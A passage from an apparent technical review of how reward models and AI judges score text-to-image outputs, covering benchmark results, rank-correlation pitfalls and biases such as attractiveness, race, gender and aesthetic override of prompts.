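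VQAScore did best with GPT-4o as its question-answering model. It beat the best open-source score by 0.11 when choosing texts and 0.13 when choosing images, and it scored at least 0.6, equivalent to 80% accuracy, in every category. But scoring 1,000 images took about 55 minutes with GPT-4o and 40 minutes with VQAScore's usual model, compared with about one minute for PickScore. Training a generator can require scoring a very large number of images, so developers have a practical reason to use the weaker, faster rewards.

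### A score trained on contrasting pairs

Leiter and colleagues also used their generated data to train a score of their own, CROCScore. It asks Phi-4-multimodal, a fairly small model from Microsoft, whether the image shows the content of the prompt, and subtracts one probability from the other:

score = P(Yes) − P(No)

The model was trained on 12,000 pairs of prompts and images to answer "Yes" for matching pairs and "No" for the rest. Slightly more than half of the pairs were mismatched, to make the model more critical.

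On the human-checked dataset, training improved the score in 14 of 16 comparisons, including gains of 0.09 for actions and 0.04 for counting. CROCScore had the best average of the open-source scores, but Phi-4 without the training was only 0.04 to 0.05 behind. On Winoground, the group score rose from 42.8% to 46.8%, just above VQAScore's 45.8% in the same test. The image score rose from 52.2% to 55.8%, just below VQAScore's 57.5%.

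Leiter and colleagues then compared CROCScore with human ratings on GenAI-Bench, a collection of generated images with prompts that combine several operations. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.452 for the untrained version. Training had made the score better at detecting a wrong finger or a wrong number, but it barely changed the score's agreement with the human ratings.

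## Agreement between reward models and human raters

CROCScore's results suggest that detecting errors in contrasting pairs differs from agreeing with human ratings. Developers usually test for agreement. They collect generated images, have people rate them, and check how closely the reward follows the ratings.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Researchers rank the same n images once by reward and once by human rating. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of image i, and there are no ties,

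ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Twelve scores and eight kinds of prompt

Kasaei and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 scores on 2,400 images. The prompts, images and human ratings came from T2I-CompBench++, an existing benchmark with eight prompt categories. The table gives results for eight of the scores in six of the categories. DA Score, the only one not yet mentioned, is computed by asking a question-answering model about each object and its attributes.

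| Score | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D spatial relations | Counting | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.535 | 0.369 | 0.223 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.516 | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.167 |
| HPS (first version) | 0.219 | 0.440 | 0.601 | 0.410 | 0.471 | 0.270 |
| ImageReward | 0.580 | 0.520 | 0.734 | 0.394 | 0.484 | 0.424 |
| DA Score | 0.772 | 0.463 | 0.711 | 0.318 | 0.462 | 0.488 |
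| TIFA | 0.684 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.311 | 0.526 | 0.519 |
| VQAScore | 0.678 | 0.405 | 0.701 | 0.533 | 0.473 | 0.638 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.056 | 0.195 | 0.078 | 0.136 | 0.036 | 0.051 |

No score agrees best with human raters in every category. DA Score is best on colour, the subject of its questions, and VQAScore is best on two-dimensional relations and complex prompts. ImageReward is best on shape and texture, ahead of every question-based score. All the scores do poorly on three-dimensional relations, such as one object being behind another, where DSG has the highest correlation at 0.427. If the images are spread evenly over the categories, each correlation rests on about 300 images and has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so ImageReward's 0.484 and VQAScore's 0.473 on counting are effectively tied.

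The aesthetic predictor's low figures suggest that these raters judged how well images matched the prompt and mostly ignored visual appeal. If so, their ratings are a fairer test of faithfulness than the preference data on which a similar predictor agreed with people 76.8% of the time. Preference training had mixed effects on agreement with these ratings. PickScore correlates with them less well than CLIPScore does in seven of the eight categories, although it starts from a larger CLIP model. The first HPS does better than CLIPScore in six.

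ImageReward beats PickScore in all eight categories. This may be partly because its network combines image and text before scoring. A score using BLIP-2, a later relative of that network, reached only 0.250 on colour, so ImageReward's training on human rankings probably helped too. The comparison is loose because the BLIP-2 score uses a different method, which Kasaei and colleagues describe as captioning the image and comparing the caption with the prompt.

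They also fitted a linear model for each category to predict the human rating from all 12 scores. PickScore's coefficient is 2.467 for colour and −2.801 for three-dimensional relations. Coefficients often swing this much when predictors overlap heavily, and they also depend on each score's scale, so they are weak evidence of which score to trust. They do suggest that the scores carry partly different information.

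All the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2, and four other methods of the same period, so the correlations are limited evidence about current generators, which make different mistakes.

### Why a word-matching score can agree with people

ImageReward's result of 0.580 on colour is compatible with its below-chance group score on Winoground because ordinary images rarely contain the kind of error that Winoground's matched pairs test for. Older generators often left out an object or gave it a colour that the prompt didn't mention, and a reward model can detect both errors by checking for each word separately.

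Suppose that people judge 100 images for prompts like "a red cube and a blue sphere". They find 50 faithful, 40 that lack a named object or colour, and 10 that have the colours swapped. The word-by-word sum gives full marks to the faithful and the swapped images and a lower score to the other 40. Its rank correlation with the human verdicts is

ρ = (50 × 40 − 10 × 0) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) ≈ 0.82

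The first product is the number of faithful images with a high score times the number of unfaithful images with a low score. The second is the number of faithful images with a low score times the number of unfaithful images with a high score. The denominator is the square root of the product of the numbers of faithful, unfaithful, high-scoring and low-scoring images. The resulting correlation is higher than any figure in the table, even though the score does not measure binding at all. If 40 images had swapped colours and only 10 lacked something, the correlation would fall to 0.33. If every unfaithful image were a swap, all 100 images would get the same score, so the score could not predict the verdicts.

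A reward's correlation with human ratings therefore depends heavily on which errors the generators make. As generators get better at including everything the prompt names, swaps and wrong arrangements will probably make up more of the remaining errors. A reward that relies on surface correlates could then agree less with human raters, even though the reward itself has not changed.

A correlation over a whole category can also mislead because it mixes images made for different prompts, and some prompts are much harder to draw than others. A reward that gave low scores to every image for a hard prompt would correlate with the ratings even if it couldn't tell a good image from a bad one. This kind of agreement doesn't help in selection and training, which use the reward to compare images for the same prompt.

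### Ordering images by their errors

A better test would have many images per prompt and an objective order among them. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, T2IScoreScore, with 165 prompts and 4 to 76 images for each. The images for each prompt form a graph that starts from faithful images and adds one error at each step. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one branch leaves out the fruit, another makes the shirt blue, and both lead to images with both errors. A score only has to rank images along a path, so nobody has to decide whether missing fruit is worse than a blue shirt.

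The errors came from three sources. The researchers produced some deliberately, using prompts written to leave something out. Others came from stock photographs, grouped so that they shared objects and people. For the third set, the researchers generated many images from one prompt and recorded the errors that occurred. The ordering score is the rank correlation between the number of errors and the metric's score, averaged over paths and multiplied by 100. Its sign is reversed so that higher is better.

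| Score | Staged errors | Photographs | Naturally occurring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| TIFA with InstructBLIP | 80.2 | 65.1 | 71.6 |
| DSG with InstructBLIP | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

On naturally occurring errors, only 4 of the 14 question-based scores tested beat CLIPScore, and the best of them won by less than four points while using roughly a million times as much computation. Saxon and colleagues conclude that scores that need little computation, like CLIPScore, are sufficient or even preferable for capturing objective errors.

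That claim goes too far. DSG with GPT-4V led by almost 16 points on the photographs, where the shared objects and people make it harder to succeed by recognising what is present. The calculation above would also predict CLIPScore's good result on naturally occurring errors if many of these errors were missing or wrongly coloured objects. The comparison omits VQAScore and all preference-trained rewards, and its question-answering models date from 2023 or earlier.

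The ordering measure slightly disadvantages CLIPScore because it almost never produces ties, while scores that count correct answers produce many. If four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect correlation. Scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 give only about 0.95 under the usual treatment of ties, even though no image scores higher than one with fewer errors.

CLIPScore also came first on the benchmark's other main measure, separation, with 90.3 on naturally occurring errors against 80.5 for the best question-based score. This measure takes the scores of two neighbouring groups of images and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

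D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) is the share of images in the first group that score x or less, and F₂(x) is the same for the second. Because of the absolute value, a metric gets credit for separating the groups even if it puts the worse group on top. Small groups also inflate the figure. With one image in each group, any two different scores give D = 1, and with three in each, random scores without ties would average about 0.57. CLIPScore's lead here is weak evidence that it detects errors well.

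### Scoring models and judge models

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the two families more directly in *MJ-BENCH*. Each item in their alignment test has a prompt and two images, one of which matches the prompt better in objects, attributes, actions, spatial relations or counts. A question-answering model picked the image pairs from public datasets, and people then verified them. Scoring models such as CLIPScore and HPS v2.1 gave each image a score, and a pair counted as a tie if the two scores were too close.

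| Model | Accuracy, ties counted as wrong | Accuracy, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 32.4 | 52.7 |
| CLIPScore | 38.1 | 59.5 |
| ImageReward | 50.9 | 64.7 |
| PickScore | 58.8 | 64.6 |
| HPS v2.1 | 47.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4 with vision | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2 | 69.0 |

HPS v2.1 ranks first only when ties are excluded. The ratio of its two figures shows that it picked a winner in about two thirds of the pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini Ultra. Counting half of the undecided pairs as correct would give HPS v2.1 an accuracy of about 64% and Gemini Ultra about 68%. This may slightly underrate HPS v2.1, since small differences in its score probably carry some information. Even so, none of these models was reliable in 2024, and the best judge models had only a modest advantage.

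The smaller judges' choices also depended on the order of the images. InternVL, an open model that received both images at once, chose correctly 75.8% of the time when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Its average of 55.3% is only slightly above guessing. Qwen-VL-Chat had the opposite bias, choosing correctly 31.1% of the time when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second. Delisle and Perona found the same kind of order effect in a much newer model.

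### Pairs from newer generators

Results from 2024 provide little evidence about current judges or images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2026) includes 1,000 pairs of images from newer generators, such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Three professional annotators compared each pair on several criteria, then rated their overall preference on a seven-point scale. A reward succeeds on a pair if it ranks the majority's preferred image higher.

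| Score or judge | Agreement with human preference (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | 54.0 |
| HPS v2 | 54.7 |
| VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 58.6 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 |

With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so CLIPScore did no better than guessing and the gap between VQAScore and PickScore is too small to be meaningful. The newest judge in the test, Gemini 3 Pro, is from November 2025, so its 74.4% is best read as a lower bound on what judge models can do now.

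The human annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time, but the gap between that figure and the judges' scores partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. Nine judge models first compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped any pair for which at least 90% of the verdicts were the same, which removed comparisons that were easy for machines. They then dropped pairs on which the annotators differed widely, had no clear preference on average, or tied in their votes. The 95.3% applies only to the remaining pairs, about half of those annotated.

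The first filter lowered the reward models' scores, and the second raised the agreement among human raters. On ordinary pairs, the reward models would do better and people would agree with one another less. If half of all pairs were easy, and VQAScore got 95% of those and 58.3% of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be about 77%. The filtering makes sense for a benchmark meant to tell good judges apart, but it means that 58.3% is not an estimate of how often VQAScore agrees with people in normal use.

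In 57.4% of the pairs, both images come from the same generator, and these pairs are the most relevant to selection and training. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of them, compared with 79.7% of pairs from different generators. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 59.1% and 71.0%. When one generator is better than the other, a judge can often identify the preferred image by its general quality, but that cue is mostly missing when the same generator made both.

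Asking each model the same question nine times and taking the majority vote raised accuracy across the benchmark's four tasks by only about one point for the GPT and Gemini models, and did not improve accuracy for the Qwen models. Voting should have removed more of the errors if they came mainly from random variation, so the judges seem to disagree with people for more stable reasons.

### Preference is not faithfulness

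VQAScore may disagree with the annotators partly because they were choosing the better image overall, not just the more faithful one. If both images matched the prompt equally well in 40% of the pairs, a perfect measure of faithfulness would do no better than chance on those pairs, so it would agree with people at most 80% of the time. Agreement would be lower still if people sometimes preferred a more attractive image with an error in it. VQAScore's 58.3% agreement therefore doesn't show that it misjudges faithfulness in the other 41.7% of cases.

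The two preference-trained rewards that appear in both studies, ImageReward and PickScore, ranked in opposite orders. ImageReward beat PickScore in every category of the ratings that Kasaei and colleagues used, where looks hardly mattered, but PickScore beat ImageReward by 4.6 points on the newer preference pairs. PickScore also beat CLIPScore by 7.6 points on those pairs, although it had trailed CLIPScore in most of the earlier categories. These reversals would be expected if PickScore's training taught it mainly which images people like. However, the two sets of images are also several years apart, so either the newer images or the greater role of looks could have affected the order.

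Most of UnifiedReward's 9.4-point gain over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it builds on, may not come from preference training. Hu and colleagues cite this gain, along with the gains over CLIPScore, as evidence that preference training substantially improves rewards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% when asked to compare two images, but VQAScore got 58.3% from the same model, without preference training, by reading the probability of "yes" for each image. UnifiedReward scored 59.8%, so preference training added at most a point or two to what a better way of questioning the model achieved.

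### Popular generators and faithful ones

Public arenas are a much larger source of human preferences. Users submit a prompt and vote between images from two generators, and the votes determine how the generators rank. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked whether the generators that win these votes also follow prompts most closely. Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for Arena Intelligence, which shares the arena's name.

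They took 310 of the most demanding prompts that users had submitted between January and March 2026. The prompts average about 430 words and ask for many objects, attributes, positions and counts at once. A language model divided each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for images from 11 commercial generators. The faithfulness score is the share of requirements met. Seven of the generators are enough to show the pattern:

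| Generator | Arena rank | Faithfulness, long prompts | Faithfulness, DSG's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 3 | 0.855 | 0.946 |
| Grok Imagine | 8 | 0.849 | 0.934 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 4 | 0.796 | 0.942 |
| Recraft V4 | 29 | 0.787 | 0.914 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 14 | 0.768 | 0.921 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 15 | 0.609 | 0.837 |
| Ideogram 3 | 42 | 0.523 | 0.855 |

Arena rankings predict faithfulness imperfectly in Ban and colleagues' data, although their abstract says that high rankings "fail to predict faithfulness". The rank correlation between arena position and faithfulness is about 0.65 across all 11 generators, though this estimate is quite uncertain with so few generators. Two generators account for most of the disagreement. Recraft V4 is fourth on faithfulness despite its low arena rank, and Hunyuan Image 3.0 is second from last despite a fairly high one.

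Even a strong correlation across generators would not show that voters reward faithfulness in individual images. Companies with good generators have usually improved both the look and the accuracy of their images, so people who voted on looks alone would still tend to put faithful generators near the top. Conversely, some of the mismatch may come from the prompts. Arena votes cover all kinds of requests, most of them far shorter than the 310 prompts in the test, and few voters would check 30 details before choosing. A preference-trained reward learns from choices like these, which don't reflect the errors that voters overlook.

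The faithfulness scores also depend on a judge model, so Ban and colleagues tested several on 1,810 questions about 100 generated images, using one person's answers as the reference. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference on 93.0% of questions. Answering "yes" to every question would have matched it on about 70%, because the images met most requirements. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model in the preference benchmark, answered "yes" too often. It recognised 99% of the requirements that an image met but only 49% of those it failed.

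Many of Qwen3-VL-32B's false "yes" answers concerned which object belonged where. One prompt asked for the god Vishnu with eight arms, with specified items in six hands and specified gestures for the other two. All the judges agreed on the unambiguous questions about what was present, but Qwen3-VL-32B more often answered wrongly that a given hand held the sword, the conch or the bow. This is attribute binding again, with far more parts than a cube and a sphere. A reward built on this judge would give a generator credit for about half of the requirements it had failed.

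### How reliably current models see

Newer models make fewer such errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question, which combines counting, position and negation, is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

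The models were less consistent than this suggests. The questions come in families of four, one original and three close variants, and a stricter measure requires a model to succeed across both the variants and repeated attempts. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The highest score was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some smaller, faster models scored far lower, down to 18.6%, and developers who have to score millions of images are more likely to use such models.

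Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The original questions were included only if at least one of five earlier models failed them, so the error rates are higher than they would be on randomly chosen easy questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 perception questions that people find easy.

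Neither benchmark tests models on judging generated images, but a rough calculation shows why a few percentage points of accuracy matter. A judge that checks two images against a prompt with 30 requirements gives 60 answers. It will make about two errors if it is right 97% of the time, and about four if it is right 93% of the time. Errors that affect both images alike, such as misreading the same small object in each, cancel out. If one image meets just one more requirement than the other, the remaining errors can easily outweigh that difference and put the less faithful image first.

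## Image features that raise the score whatever the prompt says

When two images match a prompt equally well, or a reward doesn't detect which matches better, other image features determine which scores higher. In the algebra used for Winoground, the term a represents the effect of these features, which is one image's advantage over another under every prompt. The low image scores on Winoground show that a is often large, but they don't identify the features that contribute to it. One way to identify them is to change a single feature of an image, keep the prompt fixed, and see whether the score changes.

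### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "young", "wearing hat" and "attractive". They used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can strengthen or weaken one attribute of a face and redraw the rest. Four random changes to each attribute of each face gave 16,000 images. Each reward scored every image against the same caption, "a photo of a face". All the images fit that caption, so a pure measure of faithfulness should give them nearly the same score.

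The table shows each score's correlation with the strength of the edit. MPS is another preference-trained reward built on CLIP. The last two rows are controls that were not trained on preferences between generated images.

| Score | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | attractive |
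| MPS | 0.49 | attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | at most 0.27 in size | heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| Aesthetic predictor | at most 0.31 in size | blond hair (0.37) |

Four of the five preference-trained rewards respond to attractiveness much more than the controls do. The fifth, ImageReward, does not clearly differ from the controls. PickScore and HPS v2.1 started as CLIP models, so they probably acquired this response in preference training. When a language model wrote a more specific caption for each image, the correlation between attractiveness and score weakened for most of the rewards and disappeared for ImageReward.

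The editing network may have changed other things besides attractiveness, such as image quality, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which were part of its training data. Its score had a modest correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections, accounting for about 12% of the variation in scores.

The raters are a likely source of attractiveness's effect on scores. In a separate experiment, 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image quality. The effect was larger when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference. ImageReward's raters had the instructions that emphasized personal taste the least, which may be why attractiveness affects its scores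 less.

Mannering and colleagues removed most of the effect afterwards by adding a correction proportional to a face's predicted attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction doesn't depend on the prompt, so it would also lower the score of an attractive face when the user asked for one.

### Race and gender

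In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used three existing sets of matched images to study race and gender. One contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, and the other two show people in various occupations and settings. Images within a matched group are meant to differ only in the person's race or gender, but the researchers acknowledge that they also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. Earrings and facial hair tend to go with gender, so the gender results are harder to interpret than the race results.

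For each reward and prompt, they fitted the score s of an image as

s ≈ β₀ + β₁ race + β₂ gender + β₃ (race × gender)

and also ranked the images within each matched group. HPS and ImageReward gave images of White people the highest average rank and images of Asian people the lowest. This held for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest" as well as for flattering ones, as it would if these rewards gave some images an advantage under every prompt.

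VQAScore, by contrast, ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones, so it did respond to the prompt, but through a stereotype. In the earlier notation, an advantage that reverses with the prompt is part of c, not a, so subtracting an image's score under a second prompt would not remove it.

Occupations had a similar effect. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps in score, about 27 on average named an occupation. The gaps followed US employment statistics, with pictures of men scoring higher for jobs that mostly men do. The gaps were smaller in the set whose pictures included uniforms and workplaces. A face alone gives no evidence that someone is a nurse, and the rewards seem to use gender as a substitute.

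Optimising images for a higher PickScore often made them more sexualised. Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO, which keeps the generator fixed and adjusts its starting noise to raise a reward. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimisation changes many features at once, so without a comparison of matched images, this result does not show that bare skin by itself raises PickScore.

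Optimisation also changed the race of the people shown when the prompt did not specify it. After optimisation with HPS, 89.2% of the images that had shown non-White people were classified as showing White people, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. The classifier was based on CLIP, so it may have misclassified some of the optimised images.

### Brightness, colour and writing

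Rewards also differ in how they respond to light and colour. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. The model made 16 versions for each prompt, which were scored with a reward, and training moved the model towards the highest-scoring version and away from the lowest. Training with HPS v2 led to bright, vivid, detailed pictures, while training with PickScore led to dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions.

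Shen and colleagues concluded this from looking at the results and did not vary brightness on its own, so the evidence is weaker than for faces. They also found that as training with HPS v2 continued, scores from other reward models kept rising while GPT-4's ratings fell, which suggests that several rewards share some biases. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards share a weakness in detecting visual artifacts.

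PickScore and HPS v2 share a base model, so their opposite colour biases probably come from their preference data. Developers can try to prevent such biases. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a reward on about 5 million votes while randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and saturation. This should make the reward less sensitive to brightness, perhaps even when a prompt asks for a dark picture.

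In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight judge models rate how well 500 generated images matched their prompts, before and after edits that each changed a single feature. Brightening the images usually had a small effect. GPT-4.1's average score rose from 1.65 to 1.72 for pictures of people and stayed at 2.81 for outdoor scenes. Writing the whole prompt across the picture had a much larger effect, raising LLaVA-1.5's average score for animal pictures from 0.83 to 1.74.

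Drawing boxes around the objects raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05. The human average for these scenes was 2.48, so part of the increase may have come from GPT-4o noticing objects it had missed. Instructing GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes made little difference, and brightening the images still raised its scores by about 6%.

A beauty filter raised the average score from four of the eight judges and lowered it from the other four. These models were instructed to rate only how well the image matched the prompt, and most had not been trained on choices between generated images. The split fits the view that preference data causes PickScore and HPS v2.1 to respond strongly to attractive faces.

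### Prompts for images that are not pretty

A bias towards attractive images does little harm to faithfulness if it only decides between equally faithful images, but it matters more when the prompt asks for something most people would find unattractive. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, using 300 captions from COCO. For each caption, they chose two to four visual qualities, such as clarity, lighting, colour or emotion, and took the description of a bad rating for each quality from an existing guide for raters. A language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then worked these descriptions into the caption, so that the new prompt asked for flaws such as blur or clashing colours.

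Ten generators each drew one image from the original caption and one from the altered prompt, and the rewards scored both images against the altered prompt. Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B again to decide which image really matched the altered prompt better, and removed ties. Using the same model to write the prompts and judge the images is a weakness, but 18 people checked a sample of 40 images, and their judgements agreed with the model's 92% of the time once ties were removed.

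The table gives two measures for each score, along with who made the choices in its training data, according to Ma and colleagues.

| Score | Accuracy | Area under the curve | Who chose between the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 0.965 | 0.888 | no preference training |
| CLIP-L | 0.913 | 0.810 | no preference training |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 | users |
| HPS (first version) | 0.835 | 0.650 | users |
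| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 | hired annotators |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 | hired annotators |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 | hired annotators |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 | mostly hired annotators |

In 62% of cases, HPSv3 gave the higher score to the image that matched the prompt less well. All six preference-trained rewards did worse than plain CLIP and BLIP, which are much older and smaller than the model HPSv3 is built on.

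Accuracy is less reliable here than it looks, because the other statistics that Guo and colleagues report imply that the unattractive image was the right answer in about nine out of ten pairs. A score that ignored the prompt and always chose the uglier image would do about as well as CLIP. PickScore may have benefited from this, since the images it produced in inpainting were dim and muted.

The area under the curve corrects for such a constant lean. It is the probability that a score favours the image meant to be unattractive more strongly in a pair where that image is right than in one where it is wrong, and guessing would give 0.5. CLIP and BLIP still come out ahead, so a constant preference for unattractive images does not fully explain their lead. HPSv3's 0.385 is below guessing, possibly because the image is usually wrong when the generator ignored the request and drew something attractive,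 which HPSv3 would score highly.

To test emotion by itself, Guo and colleagues then generated happy faces and used an image editor to make the same faces angry, afraid or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. They compared each reward's scores for the happy face and the edited one, given a prompt describing the negative emotion.

| Score | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
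| HPS v2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher four times out of five. Only the negative faces had been edited, so slight damage from editing could explain part of this. BLIP's results at least show that the emotions were recognisable.

The pattern was similar with 2,928 real photographs that deliberately used effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure. Guo and colleagues compared each photograph with a clean image generated from a description of its content alone. Even when the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated worn or faulty film, the gap was 13.2 points.

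HPSv3's training data may help explain this gap. Ma and colleagues added 57,759 photographs as examples of high quality, keeping only the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic predictor. A deliberately blurred photograph would rarely have passed that filter.

HPSv3 also gave low scores to about 10,000 paintings. Their average of 5.86 is below that of most modern generators on HPSv3's own leaderboard, though this comparison is looser because the leaderboard's images were made for different prompts. BLIP gave the paintings an average of 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models can understand such pictures, but it shows this only for BLIP. Repeating the shuffled-caption test with HPSv3 would have been more informative.

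### Misreading a prompt and overriding it

Guo and colleagues conclude that biased preference training causes these errors. They claim that in these cases the reward models interpret the prompts correctly but still give higher scores to images that don't follow them.

The first part is well supported for ImageReward, which starts from BLIP and did much worse than BLIP on every test. The comparison is less direct for the others, because PickScore and HPS v2.1 start from CLIP-H, which is larger than the CLIP-L in the table, and HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, which was not tested. A larger base would probably have handled these prompts at least as well, so preference training remains the most likely cause.

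The second part needs a different measurement. Let U be the unattractive image and P the pretty one, and write the lead of U over P under a prompt t as

g(t) = r(U, t) − r(P, t)

Let p be the ordinary caption and q the prompt that asks for the unattractive version. If a reward does not respond to the request, g(q) = g(p). A reward overrides the request when g(p) < g(q) < 0, meaning that asking for the unattractive image raises its score relative to the attractive one, but not enough to put it ahead. The difference g(q) − g(p) equals 4c in the earlier notation.

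The accuracy figures depend only on whether g(q) is positive, so they can't distinguish a reward that ignores the word "angry" from one that captures its meaning but gives it too little weight. Either reward would score zero if it always preferred the happier face. HPSv3's 19% on anger is consistent with both failures.

CLIP's and BLIP's success shows that a small model can handle such prompts, but a reward model may lose that ability during preference training. HPSv3 does worse than its own base model on matched prompts, which suggests this happened. Preference training could therefore have made it both worse at interpreting prompts and more responsive to how an image looks.

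The same uncertainty affects a result from Mannering and colleagues, who used ReNO with HPS v2.1 to optimise images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With PixArt-α, one of the generators, 20 steps of optimisation raised the average predicted attractiveness of the faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward from 0.284 to 0.348. Attractiveness also rose when the prompt used "attractive" or just "a face". HPS v2.1 may have rewarded attractiveness despite the prompt, but it may also have treated "unattractive" much like "attractive", since CLIP models often ignore negation.

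Subtracting an image's score under a second prompt, here the ordinary caption, can help repair a reward if the request affects the score but is outweighed by other influences. It doesn't help if the request has no effect on the score.

### What the raters were asked

A good defence of these rewards is that they measure which image people choose, as their developers trained them to do. Pick-a-Pic's instruction was "Click the image you personally prefer." HPSv3's annotators considered aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed rule for weighing them. Guo and colleagues accept that the rewards work as their developers claimed, but object to the goal.

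On this view, HPSv3's 38% is an error only if people would have preferred the other image. The raters who checked the answers judged which image matched the prompt, not which one they liked better. If most people would choose a sharp photograph over a blurred one even after reading a request for blur, then HPSv3 predicts their preferences correctly but is still a poor measure of faithfulness.

The source of the preferences also matters. Pick-a-Pic's users judged images for prompts they had written themselves, so someone who had asked for a gloomy, blurred street had a reason to choose it. A hired annotator judging images for someone else's prompt may have less reason to do so. The two rewards trained on users' choices were more accurate than the four trained mainly on annotators' choices, which fits this explanation. However, six rewards are too few to settle the question, and they differ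 in many other ways.

Another possible cause is how Ma and colleagues selected their data. Of the pairs that annotators judged, they trained HPSv3 only on those with more than 95% agreement. People are most likely to disagree when one image is prettier and the other is closer to the prompt, so this rule may have removed many of the examples that could have taught HPSv3 when to rank faithfulness to the prompt above beauty.

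Some developers now treat preference and faithfulness as separate goals. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* acknowledges that its preference reward does not explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, and pairs it with a faithfulness score. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes one reward for how well the image matches the text, which is meant to ignore aesthetics, and another for visual quality. The visual quality reward checks for balanced composition and realistic lighting, so whether a user who wants neither gets the image they asked for still depends on how much weight the developers give the text-matching reward.

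## What generators learn when trained on whole-image scores

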